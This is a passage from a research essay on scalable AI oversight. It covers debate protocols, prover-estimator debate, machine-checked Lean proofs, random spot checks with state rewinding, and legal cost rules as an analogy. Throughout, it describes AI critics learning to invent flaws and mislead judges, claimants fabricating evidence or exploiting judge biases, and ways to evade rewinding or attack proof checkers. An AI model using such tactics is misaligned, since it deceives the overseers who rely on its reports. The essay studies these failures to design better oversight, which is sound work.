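A critic might invent flaws because it can't tell which solutions are wrong. Kenton and colleagues tested this by holding the claimant fixed and training the critic with the correct answers in two ways. In the first, the critic acted as the judge and earned reward for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. In the second, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support correct solutions and attack wrong ones. It improved only slowly at this.

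The two rewards measure different things, so the learning curves aren't directly comparable. Still, the critic could evidently recognise many errors that it couldn't convince the judge of. Demonstrating the errors was the hard part, even though the critic was now rewarded for being right. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to teach the critic much or too resistant to changing its first impression.

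The judging rule probably made it harder for the critic to demonstrate that a solution was wrong. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. When the critic exposed a bad step, the judge could no longer rely on the claimant's derivation and might have to solve the problem itself. One demonstrated flaw was therefore not enough to defeat the solution, though it would be under the rule Irving and colleagues proposed. Judging the reasoning as well would make real flaws easier to use against the claimant, but would also give the critic more to quibble about.

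### When a false rejection matters

Neither experiment shows how critics would behave outside mathematics, and there are reasons to expect them to behave worse there. Every problem had one correct answer, so the judge had something to calculate when the two sides disagreed. A judge assessing a research plan can't do that. The critic can always say that the plan neglects some important consideration, and whether it is important may be a matter of opinion. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in such cases.

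The failure would also be harder to notice. The Qwen researchers had the answers, so they knew that the judge was rejecting correct solutions. A research plan may have no answer key, and a low acceptance rate could mean that the plans are bad or that the critic has learned to mislead. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model in place of the correct answers in future experiments, although that model might share some of the judge's biases. The little evidence from other subjects isn't encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained very small models on reading comprehension with a different debate design, and the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses instead of reasoning truthfully.

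Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence attorney who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. They discard the critic after training, so only the claimant's first answer matters to them. A critic that is hard to satisfy forces the claimant to write very convincing solutions. One of their tests supports this view. They told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, and although training never corrected its habit of inventing errors, the claimant's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic.

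This defence works only while correct answers keep winning more often than wrong ones. The runs without a word limit show what can happen when they don't. The defence also doesn't apply when people use the verdict itself, for instance to decide whether to act on an AI agent's report. In that case, every spurious objection that succeeds leads them to throw away sound work or pay someone to check it again.

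A rule that favours the critic whenever the judge is unsure would make this worse, because the critic could then win by creating doubt, which takes only a sentence. The opposite rule would bring back the problem of claimants hiding flaws that nobody can find. A more promising approach, recommended by Elasky and colleagues, is to reward critics for checks that could prove them wrong, such as a specific counterexample, and not for general disagreement. The critic who invented the age limit at step 41 would then have to quote the passage of the study that sets it, and a judge with a copy of the study could check the quotation.

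## Requiring the claimant to supply checkable support

A rule-maker can require the claimant to supply evidence before anyone objects. A claimant that says a study found liver damage must then attach the supporting passage, data or calculation, in enough detail that a person with unlimited patience could check every step. This adds work for the claimant on every report, including sound ones, but it gives the critic specific material to search for errors.

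### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out what such a rule can achieve. In their protocol, the claimant writes out the entire argument, the critic names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question. The claimant wins if the step is sound, and the critic wins otherwise.

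"Doubly-efficient" means that both the judge's work and the honest debater's work are limited. In the 2018 model, the honest debater might need unlimited computing power. Here, if the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T × log T, which is not much more than carrying out the argument once. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. A dishonest claimant can take as long as it likes to choose its lies, but it still has to write down all T steps, at least one of them wrong, and the critic can check them in order. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate, depends on leaving most of its steps unwritten.

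A critic who challenges a sound step also loses, so spurious objections should fail. But the theorem assumes that people judge single steps correctly, apart from random variation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic mistakes as an open problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

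Under this rule, the claimant in the 64-step example has to quote the passage that supports the fabricated finding at step 41. No such passage exists, so the claimant must either leave a visible gap or invent a quotation that a text search would expose. Either way, the critic can now check that step in seconds.

Requiring checkable support makes the argument longer. Suppose the claimant must break each of the 64 steps into ten smaller ones before a person could check it, so the report has 640 steps. If one report in a hundred contains a fabrication, claimants write about 64,000 steps for each fabrication and critics read as many, though each step is easier to check than before.

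Some steps call for judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. People will disagree about some studies, so the claimant states how likely a person is to call a study flawed, such as 75%. If the critic disputes this, human raters assess the study, and the claimant wins if roughly three quarters of them call it flawed. This method works only if small errors in these probabilities can't change the conclusion much, a property called stability.

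The theorem shows that the number of human ratings needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but that number is too large to be practical. The published formula requires about 20 million ratings of a single disputed step, even if an error in the claimant's probabilities shifts the conclusion's probability by no more than the size of that error.

People rate steps only during training. Once the system is in use, the claimant's answer stands unless the critic objects. The claimant therefore has to supply the support, but the critic still has to search it for errors, and users bear the risk that the critic misses one.

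### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics allows a stricter version of the rule, one that needs no critic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software such as Lean usually does this checking, and it rejects any proof with a gap.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. There was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The code was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take more than six months.

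Computers needed much less time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it also passed computer checks.

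People still had to do some work to certify the proof. Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, so volunteers ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, in case the source code was malicious. Without that precaution, an adversarial claimant could use the required support to attack the computer that checks it.

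Checking can also take more computing power than the person asked to do it has. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the writer of the Lean blog Xena to take a look. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that the writer's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the writer a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the claimant provided the means of checking as well as the proof.

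### Checking what the computer proved

A computer can confirm that the code proves a statement, but people have to check that it is the statement they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. The hypothesis takes two lines in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported on that formal statement more than a year before the proof, so the claimant could not choose the wording. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

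OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 was harder to assess. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. None of the three had code, which counts in favour of requiring code. But Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

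A statement can also be subtly wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows all three numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, it is false, and no proof of it will pass. A more dangerous mistake would make the statement too easy to prove. If the theorem were stated only for natural numbers below zero, a short proof would pass, because there are no such numbers.

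The amount of code that people have to read to rule out such mistakes varies greatly:

| Statement | Code behind it, beyond Mathlib | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None | Experts had vetted the statement |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of essential definitions | Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the key ones |
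| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines | Statement only, proposed for a public collection |

An AI-generated library supplied the definitions for the classification theorem. According to Xena, the best evidence that they are correct is that the proof went through, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning works when the claimant is making honest mistakes, but it is weaker against a claimant who picks definitions to make the proof work.

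With machine checking, the judge therefore has to check the statement instead of the proof. A shared library reduces that work, because experts can check a definition once for everyone who uses it. No such library exists for most of the 64-step report. Lean could check the report's calculations, but not whether a study's participants resembled the people the report is about.

### Spot checks without a critic

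In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on an honest critic. Debate assumes two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth. Their method removes the critic and has the judge check a random sample of the claimant's support. This works if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the human judgements or database answers behind it is wrong. A false conclusion then requires many wrong answers, and a random sample will probably include one.

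The 64-step report isn't robust, so the judge would have to check nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues suggest making claims robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Suppose the claimant rebuilt the report so that its conclusion would hold even if any 19 steps were wrong. A false conclusion would then require at least 20 wrong steps, and eight random checks would find one of them at least 95% of the time. Many reports can't be rebuilt this way, but when one can, the claimant's extra work saves the judge a lot of checking.

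A claimant that knows which steps the overseer has already checked might adjust its later answers to fit. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by using the overseer's control of the computer the claimant runs on. After the claimant works out its full support, the overseer saves a copy of the claimant's state. The overseer asks for one piece of the support, restores the saved copy, and asks for another, so the claimant has no memory of the earlier questions. The method fails if the claimant can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore.

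Guan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using the same kind of six-pixel classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The claim was that the classifier would pick a particular digit for a majority of many six-pixel glimpses. For totals from 256 to 67 million glimpses, the judge typically needed to check only 74 to 80 to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a trillion. So few checks were enough because the result was robust, in that about 30% of the answers would have had to change to reverse it. If changing 1% had been enough, the same formula would have required about 2,800 checks.

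For the largest claims, the claimant took about 0.9 seconds to compute and support the result, roughly 60 times the 16 milliseconds needed to compute it alone. That ratio is probably too high for realistic uses, because the experiment looked up each glimpse's answer in a table almost instantly. If each answer required running a large model, the extra arithmetic would matter much less. On the other hand, the experiment assumed that saving and restoring the claimant's state took no resources, which wouldn't be true for a large model.

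The digit task also didn't need the protocol. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could have estimated the majority without a claimant by sampling about as many glimpses itself. The method becomes useful when a computation does something more complicated with the answers, such as using early ones to decide what to ask next, but the experiment didn't include such a case.

### Accepting only what passes

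In *Human-LLM Deliberation*, the judge is a person who may make mistakes. The person asks the model for details and checks them, and only passed checks count towards acceptance, however persuasive the model's explanations are. The person rejects the claim if one check fails or if time runs out before enough checks have passed, so the claimant bears the risk of running out of time as well as the work of supplying details.

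More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one is another chance for a true claim to fail. The model may answer a fair question badly, or the person may slip. The report shows how severe this can be. Suppose the person picks steps at random, possibly repeating some, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a report with one fabricated step. A single check misses the fabrication 63 times out of 64, so this takes 191 passed checks. Going through the steps in order takes 64. If the report is sound, its chance of acceptance depends on how often a check goes as it should:

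| Checks of sound steps that pass | Sound report accepted, 191 random checks | Sound report accepted, 64 checks in order |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 94% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 99% |

A person who is right 99% of the time would reject most sound reports when checking at random, and almost half when checking in order. Rejecting a report after one failed check is too strict unless the claimant can ask for a second look.

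The protocol suits claims for which any error affects most checks. One of the paper's examples is multiplying two large tables of numbers. A classic test multiplies each side of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so five tests miss an error at most about 3% of the time. According to the paper's calculations, a person could do five such checks reliably with an amount of effort that would be too little for the full multiplication, though this result depends on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is.

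Its experiments are less encouraging. They used one language model as claimant and another as judge, on two sets of difficult questions. Answers that the judge accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The judge did reject most of the wrong answers that the claimant was deliberately defending. No people took part, so the experiments can't show how reliable human checking would be.

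### True claims without a short argument

The main objection to all these rules is that many true claims have no short argument that a person or computer can check. An honest claimant then has to produce a very long argument or say nothing.

Requiring Lean code for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would have held back about 400 papers to stop three known to be wrong. More errors may turn up among the 400, but on present evidence the rule would have blocked over a hundred apparently sound papers for each faulty one. If training withholds reward whenever a claim is hard to support, the model will probably learn to avoid such claims, and those may be the ones people most need its help with.

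A checkable argument can also be very long and take a lot of computation, even when nobody doubts the conclusion. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, pointed out a Lean project that had verified the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 100 million. Its code ran to 240 million lines and took over 240,000 processor hours to build. A week later, Alpöge's proof covered every height in 17 million lines, and the later version is more than 200 times shorter than that. The length of the support therefore depends heavily on which ideas the claimant has found, and a claimant can be right long before it finds a short argument.

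These examples also suggest that checkable support is getting easier to supply. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers, and offers instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. If support becomes easy enough to produce, requiring it will silence few honest claimants, at least in mathematics. Rushing formalization has risks, though. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, favour a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poorly done one would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

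*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a more theoretical reply. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations, and computer scientists widely believe that any computation can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. A human-checkable version of the AI's reasoning should therefore always exist and be at most polynomially longer. But that version could still be far too long, since squaring the length would turn a million steps of AI reasoning into a trillion.

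Expanding only the steps that the critic disputes would cost honest claimants much less, but it would also let obfuscated arguments back in.

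## Prover-estimator debate and the rule for undecided claims

A debate that follows a single branch of an argument can avoid rewarding obfuscation, but only if it changes the rule for who wins when neither side can locate an error. In the original game, a critic that can't point to the flaw loses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reverses this. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and never has to name a flawed step. The claimant, called the prover, has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate an error, the critic wins.

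Code review can work similarly. A reviewer who can't find a bug by reading a large change may still know where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) imagine a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but neither the author nor the reviewer knows where they are. The original rule would require the reviewer to find one, but the new rule lets the reviewer say that the code probably doesn't work and requires the author to show that this estimate is unreasonable.

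The change puts the risk on the claimant. It also shifts some of the work to the claimant, who has to look for mistakes in the critic's estimates, while the critic only needs to be uncertain by the right amount.

### A debate about the 64-step report

Suppose the claimant splits the 64-step report into eight sections of eight steps each. The fabrication at step 41 is then in the sixth section. The debate goes as follows:

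1. The claimant says whether the report is sound, and the critic gives a probability that it is.
2. The claimant says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and offers eight subclaims, one for each section.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the eight subclaims. These can depend on one another, so the critic can say, for example, that exactly one section is flawed.
4. The protocol draws eight true-or-false answers at random from the critic's probabilities, works out whether the report would then be sound, and compares the result with the critic's first estimate.
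5. The claimant picks one section, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for the eight steps inside it.
6. The claimant picks one of those steps and says in which direction the critic's estimate for it is wrong. The judge checks the step.

The two sides together discuss 16 subclaims instead of 64, and the judge checks one. The game is zero-sum, so the critic loses whatever the claimant gains. In the table below, p is the critic's estimate and z is the result that estimate should match (1 for true, 0 for false). The claimant's accusation, a, is 1 if the claimant calls the estimate too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right.

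| Stage | Estimate in dispute | What tests it | Claimant's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The report is sound | The claimant's own answer | r³ if an answer drawn from the estimate matches |
| Report | The report is sound | The critic's estimates for the sections | r² × a × (z − p) |
| Section | The chosen section is sound | The critic's estimates for its steps | r × a × (z − p) |
| Step | The chosen step is sound | The judge | a × (z − p) |

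Because r is less than 1, rewards grow as the debate approaches the judge. A critic that gives a false estimate at the top can either keep its later estimates consistent with it until the judge contradicts them, or switch to honest estimates and contradict itself. An honest claimant gains in both cases, and the growing rewards ensure that this gain outweighs any earlier loss.

### A flaw that neither side can find

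Suppose both sides know that the report contains one flaw, but neither has any idea where. The claimant says the report is sound, and the critic gives this a probability of zero. The critic then says that exactly one of the eight sections is flawed and that each is equally likely to be flawed, so each has a 7/8 chance of being sound. These estimates are consistent with the first, so the claimant gains nothing by comparing them.

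The claimant picks the second section, which is sound, so the critic's estimate is off by 1/8. The critic spreads that doubt over the section's eight steps and gives each a 63/64 chance of being sound, so each estimate is off by only 1/64. The claimant picks a step and says the estimate is too low. The judge finds the step sound, and the claimant gains 1/64.

A claimant that picks blindly would gain 1/64 in 63 debates out of 64. In the other, it would pick step 41 and lose 63/64, so its average gain would be zero. It would have earned r³ by admitting that the report was flawed. Under the original rule, a critic guessing at random would have missed the flaw in 63 debates out of 64, and the claimant would have won those debates.

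The result is different if the claimant knows where the fabrication is and the critic doesn't. The claimant can then steer every debate to a sound step and collect 1/64 each time. When a reader raised this in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving replied that the protocol needs the critic to know what the claimant knows. Using the same model for both sides and letting the critic see the claimant's reasoning or context should achieve this. But if the claimant is a stronger or very different model, the critic may have no defence.

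### Stability

Spreading doubt also works against some true arguments, so the protocol protects an honest claimant only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

Suppose eight sound studies support the conclusion that a drug works, and the conclusion would survive if any one of them were wrong but not if two were. If a critic gives each study a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is 0.08, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 4%, and ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all eight studies, doubts of 1% each could add up to 8%, and ρ would be 8. In general, a conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q.

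Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when the evidence consists of human judgements, which are never exact. They compare this requirement to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time to see how much the conclusion changes.

They prove two guarantees, with r set to 1/ρ and d standing for the number of levels. The first, *completeness*, protects honest claimants. If the claimant has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, then

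expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever the critic does and however much computing power it has. The second guarantee, *soundness*, limits dishonest claimants. For every strategy the claimant might use, there is a critic of limited size that ensures

average reward ≤ P/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is the share of questions the claimant answers correctly and η is a small margin chosen in advance. Soundness holds even when the argument is unstable and nobody can settle its subclaims. With two levels and ρ = 4, an honest claimant expects at least 1/64, while one that is right on 70% of questions gets at most 70% of that plus the margin. Training that increases the claimant's reward should therefore make it more accurate.

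Both sides' rewards depend on chance, and soundness concerns the average over many questions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell from a single debate whether the claimant was right. A developer could use these rewards to train a model, but someone deciding whether to trust one report would learn little from a gain of 1/64.

### What the 2026 correction changed

The main theorem in the first version was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as authors. The error was in the definition of stability, which used *conditional* probabilities, such as the chance that the second study is sound given that the first is not. The corrected definition uses the overall chance that each study is sound, called its *marginal* probability.

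For example, suppose the conclusion about the drug fails only if at least four of the eight studies are wrong, and the critic gives each study a 1% chance of being wrong. If these chances are independent, the chance of four or more failures is less than one in a million. But the critic could instead claim a 1% chance that the first four studies are all wrong together, and a separate 1% chance that the last four are. This raises its doubt about the conclusion to 2% without changing its 1% doubt about each study.

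The old definition didn't cover such a critic because it included only small changes in conditional estimates, and this critic's estimate for the second study drops from about 99% to zero once the first turns out to be wrong. An argument could therefore qualify as very stable even though a critic could still undermine it with linked doubts.

The correction also affects a proposed way to make arguments stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that any argument has a stable version if each human judgement in it has enough independent evidence, because a majority vote over the evidence corrects occasional errors. Their proof used the old definition, but under the new one a critic can suppose that all the evidence for one step fails together. Adding sources for each of the report's 64 steps doesn't help if the conclusion still needs all 64. The claimant has to find an argument whose conclusion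 would still hold if some steps failed.

### How much work the critic does

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the honest side's effort as comparable to its opponent's. In the corrected version, the critic's cost is of the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

operations, each of which may consult the claimant's strategy. Here q is the number of subclaims at each level and n is the length of the question in bits. The critic doesn't have to search the whole argument, as it would in a debate about an obfuscated argument under the original rule. If q stays fixed, the factor 2^(3q) is a constant, and "comparable" is a fair description in the terms of complexity theory.

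But that constant can be very large. With eight subclaims, 2^(3q) is about 17 million, and multiplying it by q and d² for the 64-step report gives about 537 million, before accounting for n and η. A ninth subclaim would make the bound nine times larger.

The exponential factor comes from how the proof constructs the critic. With q subclaims, there are 2^q combinations of true and false (256 for eight subclaims), and the critic needs a probability for each. The construction starts by treating all combinations as equally likely, then adjusts the probabilities whenever some test available to the claimant could distinguish them from the truth. The number of adjustments can grow with the square of the number of combinations, which gives 2^(2q). Writing out a probability for every combination adds another factor of 2^q. The first version of the theorem included only the 2^(2q) factor.

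Dividing the report into halves, then quarters and so on would need six levels, with each claim split into two subclaims. This would reduce q × 2^(3q) × d² from 537 million to 4,608. However, each extra level divides the honest claimant's guaranteed reward by ρ again, and with only two subclaims per split, it is harder to build an argument that still holds without one of them.

The length of the argument also matters, because the margin η must be smaller than the reward it could obscure. A million-step argument requires seven levels of eight-way splits, which at ρ = 4 lowers the honest claimant's guaranteed reward from 1/64 to 1/65,536. If η shrinks in proportion, that alone makes the critic's bound about a million times larger.

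These figures are upper limits, and a real critic might need far less. It is an open question whether any critic could always manage with much less. More immediately, the construction can't be carried out, because each adjustment requires the true answers, and finding those would in general take exponential computing power. The proof shows that a suitable critic exists, but a developer has to hope that ordinary training produces one. In the comments on the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau asked whether proving only that such a critic exists might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

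### Who pays for the reversed rule

Suppose now that the 64-step report is sound and the claimant is honest. The critic can still pretend that one unknown step is flawed. It gives the report a probability of zero, each section 7/8 and each step 63/64, just as before. The judge finds the chosen step sound, and the critic loses 1/64. If the critic had admitted that the report was sound, it would have lost the opening reward of 1/ρ³. Which costs it less depends on the value of ρ that the developer has built into the rewards:

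| ρ assumed by the developer | Critic's loss if it admits the report is sound | Critic's loss if it spreads doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 8 | 1/512 | 1/64 |

At ρ = 2, the critic does better by spreading doubt, so the honest claimant earns 1/64, whereas a stable argument would have earned at least 1/8. At ρ = 4, the critic is indifferent. If the report had a third level, with 512 steps, the critic would again lose less by spreading doubt, 1/512 compared with 1/256.

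The critic clearly prefers to admit the truth only at ρ = 8. But the honest claimant then earns just 1/512, and the difference between honest and dishonest claimants is too small to be much use in training. So an honest claimant whose argument depends on every step either loses to a critic that spreads doubt or wins almost nothing. If the judge checked one random step of each report, it would catch the fabrication one time in 64, which would give a stronger training signal.

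Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback and say that the protocol "errs on the side of safety". They argue that this is unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. An honest claimant also needs only one stable argument, even if it knows many unstable ones, and training should push it to find one. For code, this might mean writing enough tests to show that the program probably works even if some of them turn out to be unreliable.

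Beth Barnes, who helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the mathematics but wasn't persuaded that it should change many minds about the problem. In comments on the 2025 post, Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscation, where the task was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not to reject both. Barnes took the stability condition to exclude any argument in which errors add up, including proofs that need all their steps. The corrected definition no longer formally excludes such arguments, but as the table shows, whoever makes them gets very little under it.

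Barnes is right that reversing the default rule doesn't solve this problem. The protocol still improves on a judge who distrusts every long argument, because it can reward a long argument that is stable, and the claimant knows in advance what kind of argument will succeed. How many true claims it fails to credit depends on how many have stable arguments, and nobody has measured that. Barnes suggested that honest debaters in the earlier physics experiments might have done better if they had used more independent lines of evidence.

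Pfau offered a harder case, in which the debaters argue over whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. They can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof would be natural for a textbook. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence on that question would look like.

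In mathematics the sacrifice may not matter much. A proof usually needs all its steps, which makes it a poor fit for this protocol, but a computer can check it if someone formalizes it. The protocol is more useful for claims that a computer can't check but that have several lines of evidence, such as whether a drug works. People lose most when they need an answer that rests on a long chain of human judgements that can't be formalized or replaced with separate lines of evidence. The new rule withholds reward from good work of this kind, though Elasky and colleagues would consider that less harmful in training than rewarding fabrications.

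The reversed rule also doesn't protect against the judge's consistent mistakes. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a positive tone as probable. The claimant writes the subclaims and chooses which one the judge sees, so it could exploit this bias. The critic would lose if it disagreed with the judge, and it would also lose if it predicted the judge's errors, because its own estimates would then be inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and thought other protocols might withstand some kinds of it.

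### The first training experiment

Guan and Hou tried to train language models with this protocol. The claimant and critic both began as one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, which are very small by current standards. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, and each check was a majority vote over several attempts.

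Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The researchers updated the critic every round and the claimant every fifth round. This follows the theory, which assumes the critic has already adapted to the claimant's current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the claimant.

Neither side learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The claimant's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far training had moved it from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the claimant's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The critic gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even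 though it had access to the passage.

According to the paper's abstract, the agents settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the critic's weaknesses or no longer conveying any information. The measurements better support the second description, since a claimant that had learned to exploit the critic should have earned more as training went on. Guan and Hou write that an untrained claimant would probably have behaved much the same.

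They also describe the failure as structural and not a matter of scale, but this is hard to accept given the limitations they list, which include the small models, the shallow debates and the lack of any test with deliberately hidden flaws. Their critic also learned from the judge's labels for individual subclaims and was rewarded for matching them, whereas in the protocol the critic's reward is the opposite of the claimant's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the reversed default rule works, although it suggests that small models can't yet break a claim into sensible parts or estimate how likely each part is.

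The paper's review of earlier research is unreliable. It lists Shlegeris and Perez as co-authors of the short-story study by Michael and colleagues, but neither was an author. It cites a 2019 paper on debate by Perez and others called "Finding cruxes for disagreements with language models", but the reference leads to *SAMSum Corpus* (Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues, 2019), which presents a collection of summarised chat messages. It says that the 2018 debate theorem applied to debaters with limited computing power, but the theorem assumed unlimited power. It also says that the judge chose which subclaims to examine, when the debaters did.

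A better test would need models that can already do both jobs reasonably well. Guan and Hou suggest training the critic alone until its probabilities are accurate, then training both sides, and then introducing hidden flaws. Irving wrote in the comments on the 2025 post that debate experiments since the original physics work had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and hoped for new datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes would prefer experiments in which well-trained human judges study each debate closely. Barnes argued that the standard should be whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, because testing whether they beat a baseline by a significant margin requires so many debates that each has to be cheap and shallow.

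## How courts assign legal costs and the burden of proof

Courts decide separately who has to prove a disputed claim and who pays for the dispute. A burden-of-proof rule determines which side loses if nobody produces convincing evidence. A cost rule determines whether the winner recovers any of its legal costs. A defendant can therefore win because the plaintiff proved nothing and still have a large legal bill. The plaintiff, who brings the suit, roughly corresponds to the claimant in a debate, and the defendant to the critic.

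### Who pays

Under the *American rule*, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Under the *English rule*, the loser also pays the winner's lawyers. According to *Indemnity of Legal Fees* (Katz, 1998), most Western countries follow some version of the English rule, but none applies it in full. Judges award only the costs they consider reasonable, which are often less than the winner paid. Parties can also agree in advance to depart from the American rule. Some apartment leases, for example, make tenants pay the landlord's lawyers in a dispute over rent but don't require landlords to pay the tenant's.

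Under many American civil rights, consumer and antitrust statutes, a winning plaintiff can often recover its lawyers' fees from the defendant, but a winning defendant usually can't recover its own. England has had a one-way rule for personal injury claims since 2013. Claimants who lose normally don't have to pay the defendant's costs, but the court can remove this protection if it finds that they were fundamentally dishonest, for example by inventing an injury.

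American judges can also make a party pay for a baseless filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation. A judge can fine violators or make them pay the resulting legal fees. But an opponent seeking a penalty must first send its motion to the other side and wait 21 days. If the other side withdraws or corrects the filing in that time, the opponent can't take the motion to the judge. The waiting period doesn't apply when judges act on their own initiative, as some have against lawyers who cited cases invented by AI.

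The 21-day withdrawal period saves both sides the cost of arguing about honest mistakes. But the opponent has already paid to find the flaw before it sends its motion, and Rule 11 does not require a claimant who withdraws to reimburse it. Someone who makes many doubtful claims and withdraws the ones that opponents catch therefore risks little under this rule. The people who sent fabricated reports to curl were in a similar position, because they lost nothing when a report was rejected.

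Patent law has no such waiting period. In "exceptional cases", a judge can award lawyers' fees to whichever side wins. Courts used to require clear and convincing evidence that the loser's case was both baseless and brought in bad faith, unless the loser had behaved improperly. The Supreme Court relaxed this test in Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness (2014). A case is now exceptional if it stands out from others for the weakness of the loser's position or the unreasonable way the loser litigated. The winner only has to show that this is more likely than not.

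### One suit under four cost rules

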